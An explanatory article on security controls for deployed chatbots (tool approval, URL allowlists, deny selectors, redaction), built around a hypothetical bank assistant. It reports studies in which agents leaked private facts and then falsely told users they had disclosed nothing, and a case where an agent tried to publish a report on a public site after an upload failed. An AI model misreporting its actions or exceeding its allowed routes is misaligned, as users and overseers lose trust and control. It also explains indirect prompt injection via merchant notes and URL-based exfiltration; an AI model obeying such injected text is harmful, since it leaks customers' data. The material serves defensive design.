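# Tool approvals, URL allowlists, deny selectors and browser-side redaction in deployed chatbots

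## What a chatbot can read, do and leak

A deployed chatbot is a language-model assistant in live use, often embedded in a company's website. A language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Early chatbots of this kind only answered questions. Many now also read the web page the visitor is viewing and call tools, which are ordinary programs that can look up an order, send an email or fetch another page. Text the chatbot reads can mislead it, and private data it handles can reach people or companies that should not have it. Operators, the companies that run these chatbots, commonly limit the damage with four settings: approval before a tool runs, a list of permitted web addresses, rules that hide or block parts of a page, and redaction of personal data before it leaves the browser.

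Small organisations run such chatbots too. For *When AI Meets the Web* (2025), Kaya, Landerer and colleagues searched a public web archive for traces of 17 chatbot plugins, which are ready-made add-ons for websites. They found the plugins on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and on 17,474 by April 2025, including those of local governments, universities and airports. In a spot check of 200 sites, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

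### How text goes in and tool calls come out

Before each answer, the chatbot's software assembles a single input for the model: the operator's instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, the page context (the text, structure or screenshot of the web page) and any results the tools have returned. The software splits this input into tokens, mostly short pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

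OpenAI (2025) publishes the exact message layout for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. Each message opens with a marker and the name of a role, and the messages follow one another in a single string. When instructions conflict, the five roles take priority in this order: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. The operator's instructions normally go in the developer message. A web page fetched by a tool arrives under the tool role, which has the lowest priority.

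The model's output is text too, but some of it takes the form of a tool call, a structured request for software to do something. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which names one tool and supplies its arguments, such as an account number. The application's code then runs the tool. The application sends the result back to the model along with the exchange so far, and the model either writes its answer or returns another tool call. The model runs nothing itself, so the operator can have the application's code check, hold or drop a request before it has any effect.

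### A bank's support assistant

A hypothetical bank embeds a support assistant in the page where customers view their accounts. The page shows the customer's full card number and a list of recent payments. Each payment has a merchant note, a line of free text that the shop typed when it took the payment, such as an order number or a thank-you. The bank controls the rest of the page, but anyone who can take a card payment can write a note.

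The assistant has three tools. A transactions tool reads the customer's payments. A refund tool takes a payment number and an amount, and credits the money to the customer. A page-fetch tool retrieves web pages, so the assistant can look up a shop's returns policy. The assistant can also press buttons on the account page for the customer, such as the one that freezes the card. The model runs on an outside provider's servers. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) lists roughly the same parts for AI agents in browsers: a user interface, an agent service with its model, and a browsing environment.

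The assistant's script can read and change the account page through the DOM (document object model), the browser's tree of all the elements on a page. The payments table is near the top of the tree, with a row below it for each payment, and each row has cells for the date, amount, merchant and note. Developers pick out elements with CSS selectors, short patterns that match an element's tag, class, identifier or attributes. The selector `td` matches every table cell, `.card-number` matches every element with the class "card-number", and `#freeze-card` matches the element with the identifier "freeze-card". A selector matches the labels that the page's developers chose, not the element's contents, so `.card-number` misses a card number that somebody has typed into a merchant note.

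A script can also collect something different from what a person sees. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) tested ten AI browser assistants on twenty websites, including that of the bank Chase. On Chase's site, the assistants omitted or garbled transaction amounts and the card's last four digits because their scripts missed "shadow" elements, which the browser keeps in separate subtrees. A page can also contain text that a script collects but no human visitor sees.

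Suppose a customer asks the assistant what Tuesday's £38 charge was. The script sends the question along with the page context, which includes the card number and every merchant note on the page. The model returns a call to the transactions tool, the bank's code runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input, including the merchant note for that payment. The model has now received the note from both the page and the tool result, and a rule that hides it on the page doesn't remove it from the tool result.

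### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions. Kaya and colleagues divide it into direct and indirect forms, following the OWASP Foundation, which publishes guidance on software security. In direct injection, the attacker is the person using the chatbot, such as a bank customer who persuades the assistant to refund a purchase that had nothing wrong with it. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in content that the chatbot will read later, and it takes effect while an innocent user is asking about something else. The merchant note is one place an attacker could put such an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* covers only the indirect form, because its definition requires a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. The wider definition suits a bank better, since some customers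 will try to cheat.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed value to the database separately, so that the database can never treat the value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection, because a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to favour some parts of its input, or mark the untrusted parts, but both methods try to impose a distinction that the model doesn't make.

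Role labels are the most systematic attempt to do so, and there is now some evidence about why they fail. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify each passage's label from the model's internal activity. When they then tested it on text whose style did not match its label, the classifier followed the style, so it labelled text that sounded like a user as a user's even under a tool label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where this confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. That is a correlation, but the team also found that injected text was far less effective when rewritten in a neutral style with its argument intact.

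Role labels still give some protection against injected text, but many operators use plugins that weaken it. Of the 17 plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined, seven put text collected from the website into the system role, where the model gives it the most authority. Eight plugins, in use on about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking that it was genuine. In their experiments, injected text succeeded more often when a plugin broke the role boundaries than when it kept them.

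Their study also contains the closest real parallel to the merchant note. Fifteen of the plugins could automatically gather text from the host website, and none of them separated the owner's text from outsiders' comments and reviews. The team picked 100 online shops with working chatbots, 36 of which displayed customer reviews on their product pages. They asked each of those 36 chatbots about a customer's complaint, and 13 answered with details from the reviews. The true share is probably higher, because the team asked each chatbot at most five questions and several declined to discuss customers. The test measured only exposure, since the team planted nothing on the live sites, but it shows that an attacker doesn't need to control a suspicious website. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's guidance for people who build browser agents, also warns of malicious instructions in the third-party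 parts of otherwise trustworthy sites.

Running the model locally does not prevent prompt injection. Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes successful injections against one product that runs in the cloud and another that runs entirely on the user's own computer. Both put trusted instructions and untrusted content into one input. If the invented bank ran its own model on its own premises, the merchant note would be as dangerous as before. This would solve a separate problem, because the card number would no longer go to an outside provider.

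### Two kinds of leakage

Data leakage is private data reaching a party that should not have it. When an attacker causes this deliberately, it is usually called exfiltration. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Willison (2025) names three things that are dangerous in combination: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. In the bank's assistant, these are the card number, the merchant note and the page-fetch tool. Even a tool that only fetches pages can leak data, because every request sends the page's address to somebody's server, and the address can contain data. OpenAI gives the example of an agent with access to a user's email that searches for bank statements and sends them to an attacker.

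Data also leaks when nobody is attacking. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* treats it as a separate risk that a model may give a connected tool more data than the user intended "without an attacker behind it". Data may also go to the model provider. Nine of the ten assistants that Vekaria and colleagues audited produced their answers on a server, so they had to send page content out of the browser, often the entire DOM. One assistant, Merlin, also collected what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on a US tax page, and sent the user's raw questions to Google Analytics. Such cases fit the assumption in *PrivWeb* (2025), a design for a privacy tool, that the agent is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it does the user's task but may gather too much data and pass it to its developers or others. At the invented bank, the card number goes to the provider with the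 customer's first question, even one about opening hours.

Agents can over-share without typing any private text. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gave shopping agents on Amazon and eBay a task along with irrelevant personal details. Over 1,080 runs, the agents disclosed those details about five times as often through clicks, scrolling and choice of filters as through the words they typed. For example, an agent that opens a category for the recently divorced while shopping for glucose test strips suggests to the site that its user is recently divorced. A language model did part of the judging, and the agents ran on models that are now old, so the ratio may not hold for current ones.

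*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested the same weakness across two websites. Agents learned a private fact on one site, such as the user's trade union, then did a task on another that offered an option tied to that fact and an equally good general one. Although the user had told them to reveal nothing, the agents chose the revealing option in 61.1 per cent of sessions. In about a third of those sessions, they then assured the user that they had disclosed nothing. A filter that looks for card numbers would not catch this kind of leak, because the agent reveals the fact by clicking an option. The researchers built every test site to offer a revealing choice, which real sites often will not, so the figure measures how agents behave when given such a choice, not how often they face one.

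### Where the four controls act

The controls act at different points in a request's path through the bank's system, and the earliest ones limit what enters the model. Browser-side redaction replaces sensitive values with placeholders before the data leaves the browser, so the provider receives a tag instead of the card number. A deny selector is a CSS selector that specifies elements the chatbot may not read or may not operate. It can keep the merchant notes out of the page context entirely.

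Deny selectors also control which page elements the assistant may operate. The bank might let it press "download statement" but not "freeze card". The selectors apply only to the page, so they don't restrict the refund tool, which runs on the bank's servers and doesn't need a button.

Approval rules determine which tool calls run. The bank can let the transactions tool run without approval and require a person to approve every refund. It also needs an approval default for calls that no rule covers, which can be to run the call, ask a person, ask a reviewing model, or refuse. Whom to ask depends on the attack. The customer may notice that something is wrong if a merchant note triggered the refund, but a cheating customer's approval offers no protection, so bank staff have to decide in that case.

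A URL allowlist restricts the assistant's page-fetch tool to listed addresses or domains. This makes it harder to send data to a stranger's server, but it doesn't keep the input from the provider, which receives it before the tool fetches any page.

Many of these controls are deterministic, meaning that ordinary code outside the model enforces a rule and gives the same result whatever the model was told. Chrome for Developers classes URL limits and user confirmation as deterministic, unlike probabilistic measures such as telling the model to treat marked text as data. Confirmation is only partly deterministic, because code can guarantee that the question appears, but the answer comes from a person who may be hurried or deceived. Redaction has a similar weakness when software has to guess which strings are personal.

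### Lower risk and a guarantee

A guarantee is a property that holds against every attack within stated assumptions. Most of the evidence about chatbot security instead shows a lower rate of successful attacks in tests. If testers plant 1,000 malicious merchant notes and the assistant obeys ten of them, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) is 1 per cent. If each of an attacker's notes independently had that chance, at least one of 300 would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who repeats one failed trick may never succeed, but one who uses each failure to revise the next note (an adaptive attack) may need far fewer than 300 attempts.

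If every request from the page-fetch tool passes through an allowlist check, and the check parses addresses exactly as the fetching software does, the tool will contact no unlisted server, whatever a merchant writes. This guarantee is useful but much narrower than a promise that the card number will not leak. That wider promise fails for formal reasons.

Chrome for Developers says nobody can guarantee safety inside the model, and OpenAI takes much the same view. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's browser agent, calls deterministic guarantees "challenging" and expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, but argues that constant testing and retraining can reduce the real-world risk. David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the tools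 could do, and warns that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. For example, a bank that could not tolerate a single refund triggered by an attacker would have to avoid giving the assistant a refund tool.

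## How tool approval settings work, from product documentation

An approval setting determines what the chatbot's software does with a tool call before running it. The mechanism is similar across products, but they differ in what happens when no rule is set and in how many later calls a single approval allows.

### The approval sequence

Suppose the bank's customer disputes Tuesday's £38 charge and asks for the money back. The model returns a call to the refund tool. Before running the call, the bank's code checks it against the approval rules. If the rules require a person's consent, the code stores the call and displays an approval card, a small panel that shows the tool and its arguments. If the person approves, the code runs the stored call and passes the result to the model. If the person refuses, the code reports the refusal to the model, which either explains it to the customer or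 proposes a different call.

A tool call's arguments matter as much as the tool's name. A refund of £38 and a refund of £3,800 use the same tool, and when a tool sends data out, the arguments contain that data. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the application that calls them for the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the July 2026 release, recommends that clients show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server, so that the user can catch data before it is sent out.

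Tool approval can't keep a card number in the customer's question from the model provider, which has already received the question. The customer also approves each call before seeing what it returns. If the assistant fetches a web page, text on that page may lead the model to propose another call.

### OpenAI's require_approval setting

OpenAI's API, the interface through which an operator's software uses its models, has this sequence built in for MCP tools. According to OpenAI's guide to these tools, the operator supplies the address of an MCP server, and the API fetches the server's list of tools. When the model produces a call that needs approval, the API returns an approval request containing the tool's name and arguments. The API makes the call only after the operator's application sends an approval response that refers to the request. Each approval covers one call, so a second refund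 needs its own approval.

The parameter `require_approval` can be `always`, `never`, or a filter that selects tools by name or by whether they are read-only. OpenAI's API reference gives the default as `always`, so an operator who omits the parameter receives an approval request before every call. The company's reason is that servers write their own tool definitions and may ask for data that the operator would rather not share. However, the guide's opening example sets the parameter to `never`, because the example only searches public documentation. An operator who copies it and connects it to customer records removes the default approval step, perhaps without noticing.

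Another parameter, `allowed_tools`, limits which of a server's tools the model can use. With these two parameters, the operator can let a tool run, require approval first, or withhold the tool. The API has no built-in option for having another model review a request, but the operator can add one because approval requests go to the operator's application, not the customer's screen. The application can show the customer a card, send the request to staff, pass it to another model or approve it automatically. The value `always` therefore ensures that the operator's code receives a request, but not that a person sees it.

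The reference lists no approval parameter for ordinary functions, which the operator's own code runs. A bank that connects its refund tool as an ordinary function has to write its own code to hold refunds for approval.

Operators should also test the filter before relying on it. In *Response API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that an empty list of exempt tools switched off approval for every tool, although it should have exempted none. This is one unconfirmed report, but a few harmless test calls would show whether approval requests arrive.

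### ChatGPT's permission levels

In ChatGPT, OpenAI also supplies the card, and the user answers it. The tools belong to apps, which are connections to outside services such as email or file storage. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four standing settings, though not every account or app offers all of them. With "Always ask", ChatGPT asks before reading from the app or changing anything. "Allow read actions" removes the prompt only for reading. "Allow low-risk actions" lets ChatGPT take actions it rates as low-risk without asking, while riskier actions may need confirmation or be refused. "Allow all actions" removes the remaining prompts for supported actions. OpenAI warns that this last setting carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide and workspace-wide menus, although it may be available for a single app.

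OpenAI says the low-risk setting applies when no other policy overrides it, so it appears to be ChatGPT's default for approvals, and a more permissive default than the API's. OpenAI lists actions that may need extra review, such as sending a message, deleting a record, changing who can see a file, making a purchase or sharing health information. The list gives examples, not a definition, so a user on the low-risk setting relies on OpenAI to decide which actions are low-risk.

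The card offers up to four options. "Deny" stops the action, and "Allow once" permits that action alone. "Allow low-risk actions" permits it and future low-risk actions through the same connected account. "Always allow" permits future supported actions without repeated prompts. OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" to members of managed workspaces (accounts that an organisation administers), for connections that are available automatically, or for actions that need additional safety review. ChatGPT refuses some sensitive actions without showing a card.

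OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes the approval settings for administrators of managed workspaces. They can require confirmation for all reads and writes, for writes only, or only for important or sensitive actions, or they can allow broader use. According to the white paper, ChatGPT always asks before an external write. The more recent help page contradicts this by describing two settings that allow some writes without a prompt.

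The white paper also covers actions that an app's developer adds later. Administrators can enable all new actions, enable only new reads, or keep new actions off until someone reviews them. An administrator who selects all of an app's read and write actions also automatically enables future ones.

### How far one approval reaches

An approval through OpenAI's API covers one call, while "Always allow" in ChatGPT covers every supported action on a connected account. Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude operate web pages, also offers a scope between these two. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a choice between allowing one action and allowing all actions on a website. In an older version of the extension's side panel, the user instead approves a plan that names the websites Claude will visit, and Claude then works within that plan.

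Approval for a whole website is broad. On the bank's account page, it would cover both the button that downloads a statement and the one that freezes the card. Anthropic narrows this permission by having Claude ask again before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. It also bars some actions in every mode, including purchases and permanent deletions. Another barred action is completing instructions from emails or web content, which is close to a ban on obeying prompt injections. Ordinary code can't reliably recognise such instructions, so at least this item is an aim rather than a deterministic control.

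Broad approvals also tend to accumulate. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen asked people to approve individual actions, 16 let them set boundaries such as permitted folders or network ranges, and 14 let them write policies. Wang, Li and Tian object that each "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and they found only two products with any support for narrowing it again.

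That count may be too strict, since Claude in Chrome lists the sites a user has approved and lets the user revoke each one, though the user has to remember to do so. The survey used public documentation to count which mechanisms each product had, so it shows that approval is common but doesn't measure how well it works.

### Reads, writes and the read-only mark

Many default approval settings treat reads and writes differently, because a write may be hard to undo and a read changes nothing. But a read can still leak data. For example, a web page can get the model to take a customer's email address from a company's records and put it in a URL that the model then fetches. To prevent this, OpenAI suggests splitting work that needs both the records and the web into two requests. The first has only web search and collects public facts. The second receives those facts and has only the internal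 records tool, so the model never has customer records while it can reach the web.

In MCP, a developer can add four yes-or-no labels to a tool's definition, including one for whether the tool only reads data. Any missing label defaults to the riskier answer.

| Mark | What it tells the client | Assumed if missing | What the client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Whether the tool only reads | No | Skip the confirmation if yes |
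| `destructiveHint` | Whether its changes can destroy something | Yes | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Whether repeating the same call is safe | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Whether it deals with outside parties or content | Yes | Check the output for untrusted text |

Each server's developer sets these marks for the server's own tools. On its blog, Model Context Protocol (2026) calls all four marks hints and warns that a server can mark a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created the standard, asked how a client could use a mark that it cannot trust. The project compromised by requiring clients to treat marks as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and letting each client decide which servers to trust. Most clients trust any server that the user chooses to install.

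The read-only filter in OpenAI's API matches tools that the server itself has marked as read-only. An operator who exempts all read-only tools from approval therefore relies on the server's labels, including those on tools it adds later. Exempting tools by name avoids that problem, but it doesn't protect against a server that changes what a named tool does, which OpenAI also warns about.

Chrome for Developers gives similar advice about WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents in the browser. It says an agent should assume that a tool changes something unless the tool's description or `readOnlyHint` clearly states otherwise. This works well when information is missing but not when it is dishonest, because the website writes both the description and the hint. Chrome for Developers also warns that websites may hide malicious instructions in their tool definitions. A company that writes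 its own tools largely avoids this problem because it can check what they do.

The MCP standard does not strictly require a human in the loop, so a product can comply without asking anyone to approve tool calls. Under the July 2026 release, there "should" always be a person who can refuse a tool call, and applications "should" present confirmation prompts. In technical standards, "should" marks a strong recommendation that a developer may depart from for good reason, whereas "must" marks a requirement. The rule about untrusted marks is a "must". The current Model Context Protocol draft keeps both wordings and still prescribes no particular way of involving the user.

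### From asking a person to asking a model

During 2026, Anthropic moved Claude Code, its main coding agent, away from asking people for approval. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, which is very different from a customer-service chatbot issuing a bank refund. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the earlier default, under which Claude Code asked for approval before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews each call instead.

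Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users who had set a different default kept it, and enterprise customers still had to opt in. Anthropic argued that people were approving prompts out of habit, and reported that in its own tests the reviewing model caught more dangerous commands than people did.

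The new sequence still begins with the user's permission rules, but auto mode sets aside any rule that would allow almost anything, such as one that permits every Python command. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), a separate model then reads the conversation and checks whether the action matches what the user asked for. It blocks actions that go beyond the task, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile content.

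When an action is blocked, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person about each action. Anthropic designed the reviewing model never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party. To do that, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. The case shows a weakness of rules that cover one tool at a time, since an agent that can't use one tool may use another with the same effect.

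Wang and colleagues argue against relying on a reviewing model, because an attacker who can mislead the first model may mislead the reviewer in the same way, and because users' requests are often too vague to check an action against. Chrome for Developers describes a partial answer to the first objection, a "critic" model that is given the user's request and the proposed call but usually not the untrusted content. This critic would flag a proposed refund if the customer had only asked about opening hours. But if the customer had asked for a refund, the critic couldn't check whether the payment number was right, because the information needed for that is in the content it wasn't given.

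In April, Wang and colleagues found no product that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent, and took this as evidence that people are indispensable. Claude Code's new default now relies on such a check, so the finding is out of date. The practice has also spread beyond coding. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans. Claude in Chrome uses the same mechanism, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, and users can turn it off. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves and to keep watch when a browser task involves money.

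All these products act for the person using them, so a check against that person's wishes makes sense. A support chatbot also has to guard against its own users. A reviewer that only checks whether a refund matches the customer's request would approve a dishonest customer's refund.

### Defaults for the bank's three tools

Suppose the bank offers its three tools through its own MCP server, so that it can vouch for how they are marked. It lists those three in `allowed_tools`, so any tool a developer later adds to the server stays unavailable until someone has decided how to treat it.

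The transactions tool should run without approval. It changes nothing, customers can already see their payments on the page, and the assistant needs the tool for most questions. An approval card would not keep out a malicious merchant note, because any customer would let the assistant read their own payments. The bank's server must check that the account belongs to the logged-in customer, whatever account number the model supplies. *Security & Privacy*, OpenAI's advice for tool builders, recommends checking every input on the server, even when the model provided it.

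Every call to the refund tool should wait for approval from bank staff, not from the customer, who may be cheating. OpenAI recommends human confirmation for irreversible operations, and refunded money may be hard to recover. Each approval should cover one refund, with no "always allow" option, and unanswered calls should stay on hold. The approval card should show the merchant, the date, the original amount and the requested amount. The bank's code should take the first three from the bank's records, not from the model's text, which a merchant note may have influenced.

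The bank's server can also reject any refund larger than the original payment before staff see it. OpenAI's white paper describes similar limits for ChatGPT's apps. For example, an administrator can restrict an email tool to recipients in approved domains.

The page-fetch tool only reads, but it can leak the card number through the addresses it requests, so a default that allows all reads would be unsafe. Asking the customer for approval would help little, since few people could spot their own data inside a long web address. Asking staff would delay every question about a shop's returns policy. The better default is to fetch pages only from addresses the bank has listed. OpenAI's filter can't apply this rule, because it sorts tools by name or read-only mark and not by the address in a call's arguments. The bank would exempt the page-fetch tool from approval, as it does the transactions tool,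 and build the address check into the tool itself.

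## How URL allowlists work, from product documentation

For the bank's page-fetch tool, a URL allowlist replaces the approval card, so it has to work without anyone watching.

### Why a web address can carry data out

In the address `https://shop.example/returns?order=417`, `https` is the scheme, which sets how to connect. The host, `shop.example`, names the server to contact. The path is `/returns`, and the part after the question mark is the query, which the site's software interprets. To fetch the page, the tool sends the path and query to the host. The shop therefore receives the order number before it replies, and still has it if the reply is an error.

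OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. An attacker who gets a model to request an address on the attacker's server with private data in it can therefore read that data in the log. The user may not notice, because software also requests addresses in the background to load an image or preview a link.

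An earlier English edition of *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's guide to Claude's page-fetching tool, warns that publishers may retain any parameters in the URLs that Claude fetches. A URL containing a customer's name would therefore leak that name to the logs of even an honest site, without anyone planning an attack.

### Checking an address step by step

Suppose the bank lets its assistant read the bank's own help pages. Its rule permits the scheme `https`, the host `bank.example` or any subdomain (a name ending in `.bank.example`), and the path `/help` or anything below it. The check runs in this order:

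1. Parse the address into its parts, using the same parser as the fetching software. If two parsers disagree about where the host ends, the check may approve one server while the tool contacts another.
2. Check the scheme. Some schemes don't lead to a website at all, and `javascript:` runs code. Jitterbit, whose App Builder lets companies assemble their own applications, always blocks `javascript:`, `data:` and `vbscript:`, whatever the list contains.
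3. Normalise the host by converting it to lower case, removing any final dot and translating non-English letters into the plain ASCII form that the internet's naming system uses. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" but makes a different domain, so Anthropic advises using ASCII-only names in lists where possible.
4. Compare the host. It must equal `bank.example` or end in `.bank.example`, including the first dot. Without that dot, `notbank.example` would pass.
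5. Check the path, after resolving any `..` segments, which move up a level.
6. Repeat all these steps after every redirect, which is a reply that directs the software to another address. The check must come before the new request, because the request itself delivers the data.

Five addresses show how the rule works:

| Address | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `https://WWW.Bank.example/help/fees` | Accept | In lower case, the host is a subdomain of `bank.example` |
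| `http://bank.example/help/fees` | Refuse | The scheme is not `https` |
| `https://bank.example.shop.test/help/fees` | Refuse | The host belongs to the owner of `shop.test` |
| `https://bank.example/accounts/4417` | Refuse | The path is outside `/help` |
| `https://bank.example/help/leave?shop=417` | Accept, then refuse | The bank's page redirects to a shop that is not on the list |

A check that only searches for `bank.example` anywhere in the URL, or for `https://bank.example` at the start, would accept the `shop.test` address. But control of a host name depends on how it ends, so whoever owns `shop.test` can create any name ending in `.shop.test`, including one that starts with the bank's name.

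OpenAI thinks a list of trusted sites is not enough, partly because of redirects. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so checking only the first address can let a request reach an attacker. In Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for developers, an address reached by a redirect must pass both the organisation's list and the tool's own list, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 20 October 2026.

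The bank's rule also ignores the query, so a permitted address can have anything after the question mark. That is safe only if no outsider can read what the permitted site receives.

The same allowlist entry can match different domains in different products. For Jitterbit, `example.com` matches only that exact domain, and `*.example.com` matches its subdomains. For Claude's web tools, `example.com` also matches every subdomain, and Anthropic's *Server tools* says that a `*` in the domain causes an error. In the network setting for Claude Managed Agents, an entry matches one exact host unless it starts with `*.`.

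Support for paths also varies between tools. Claude's web search accepts an entry such as `bank.example/help`, but its web fetch tool compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches. The earlier guide described paths as supported. An operator who relied on it would find the help pages blocked and might shorten the entry to `bank.example`, which would also permit `/accounts`. Testing a few addresses that should be blocked would reveal the unintended access.

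### Where the check runs

The bank can check addresses inside the page-fetch tool, which receives the full address and can follow the six steps. This check doesn't cover links and images in the assistant's replies. If the model writes an image address containing the card number, the customer's browser requests the image as soon as the reply appears, without any tool call.

A filter in the chat window can remove such links and images before the customer sees them, but the tool's own requests don't pass through it. It also can't remove them when the reply goes to a messaging app that the bank doesn't control. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that apps such as Slack and Telegram can fetch a link automatically to show a preview, so data can leak before anyone clicks.

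A website can also tell the browser which hosts may supply images, through a header called a Content Security Policy. Microsoft used one in May 2023 to stop Bing Chat from loading images in general, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher's account. The browser enforces the policy even if the chat window's filter has a bug. But an image policy doesn't stop a customer from clicking a link or affect requests from the bank's servers.

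At the network level, a firewall or proxy can refuse outgoing connections to any destination that isn't on a list. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends this, along with blocking private addresses and internal services that an agent doesn't need. Without such a block, the bank's page-fetch tool might open an internal page that outsiders can't reach directly. But encryption usually hides a URL's path from the firewall, so the firewall can restrict hosts but not individual pages.

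A network rule also covers only the traffic that passes through it. Claude's desktop software, according to Anthropic's *Web tools*, has a list of hosts that the agent's sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) may contact. The built-in search runs outside the sandbox, so the list doesn't apply to it. With some cloud providers, the search runs on the provider's side, as part of the call to the model. A bank with the same arrangement would need separate rules for search.

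### Fixed lists and empty lists

A fixed allowlist suits a chatbot with a narrow job. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that copies customer records from another system into Salesforce, a sales database, and needs to reach only those two systems. It recommends enforcing this limit deterministically.

An empty allowlist blocks external URLs in some products and allows them in others. In Jitterbit's App Builder, the list starts empty, and until someone adds an entry, the software strips links with full web addresses and leaves only the surrounding text. Relative links, which point to pages on the same site, always work. In Claude Managed Agents, web search and web fetch return nothing if `allowed_hosts` is empty under limited networking. But *Network Access Control*, a guide to the Everruns agent platform, defines an empty list as no restriction. An operator who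 deletes the last entry there gives the agent access to the whole public web, except for any addresses on a separate blocklist.

Jitterbit describes its URL allowlist as extra protection for specific features that display untrusted content, such as replies from a language model. The list controls which links a person can click, not everything the application might fetch.

A fixed list is only as safe as the sites on it. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* warns against entries such as `*.amazonaws.com`, because any Amazon cloud customer, including an attacker, can create an address under that domain. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, Willison calls domain lists much stronger than Anthropic's other limits on fetching, provided that nobody can use the listed domains to get data out. He considers that condition tricky to meet, and researchers have since demonstrated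 leaks through permitted domains in several products.

Strict lists also have a drawback for general-purpose assistants. People visit far more sites than any company can list, and OpenAI argues that people who see frequent warnings learn to click through without thinking. This is less of a problem for the bank, whose assistant needs only the bank's own help pages and some shops' returns policies. The bank can start by listing the shops its customers ask about most and refuse the rest.

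### Rules about where an address came from

Anthropic's web fetch tool lets Claude open a URL only if it has already appeared in a permitted part of the conversation, according to *網頁擷取工具*, the Chinese edition of the current guide. By default, those parts are user messages, results of tools that the operator's own code runs, and results of earlier web searches or fetches. A URL that appears only in Claude's output or the system prompt produces an error.

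Suppose a merchant note contains an instruction to add the customer's card number to a URL and open it. The tool refuses to open the resulting URL because it has never appeared in the conversation. The tool also refuses URLs that seem to contain a password or other credential, unless the same credential is in the system prompt or the text of a user message. Neither check needs a list of sites, so the assistant can still open the returns policy of any shop that appears in its search results.

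The protection depends on how the operator assembles the model's input. When the tool appeared in September 2025, Willison pointed out that many applications paste untrusted content into user messages. If the bank's script puts the page context there, every address in a merchant note counts as permitted. An address that a shop wrote into a note can't contain private data the shop didn't already have, but a note can contain several addresses, and the model's choice among them can convey information.

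Pages that Claude has already fetched raise the same problem. Anthropic closed a similar gap in the Claude app, which now refuses links found in fetched pages, but the API still accepts them by default.

Operators can tighten the rule with the `url_sources` setting, which switches off any of the permitted sources or limits them to named tools. By default, an address that Claude invented becomes permitted once a tool repeats it, as a command that prints its own input would. An operator can exclude that tool by name, but any tool added later will still count as a source. Listing only the trusted tools avoids this. If the bank's own code ran the transactions tool, the bank should leave that tool off the list, since its results include merchant notes.

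Claude Managed Agents has used a stricter URL allowlist since 7 October 2026. According to Anthropic's release notes, the list no longer includes addresses from attached documents, MCP tools or typed commands, but it still includes links from previously fetched pages.

Anthropic says in its earlier English guide that some risk of exfiltration remains. It advises using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive, and warns about processing untrusted input alongside sensitive data, as the bank's assistant does. For such cases, it suggests disabling the tool, capping the number of fetches or adding a list of permitted domains. The bank could use the cap and the list together.

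### OpenAI's check for public addresses

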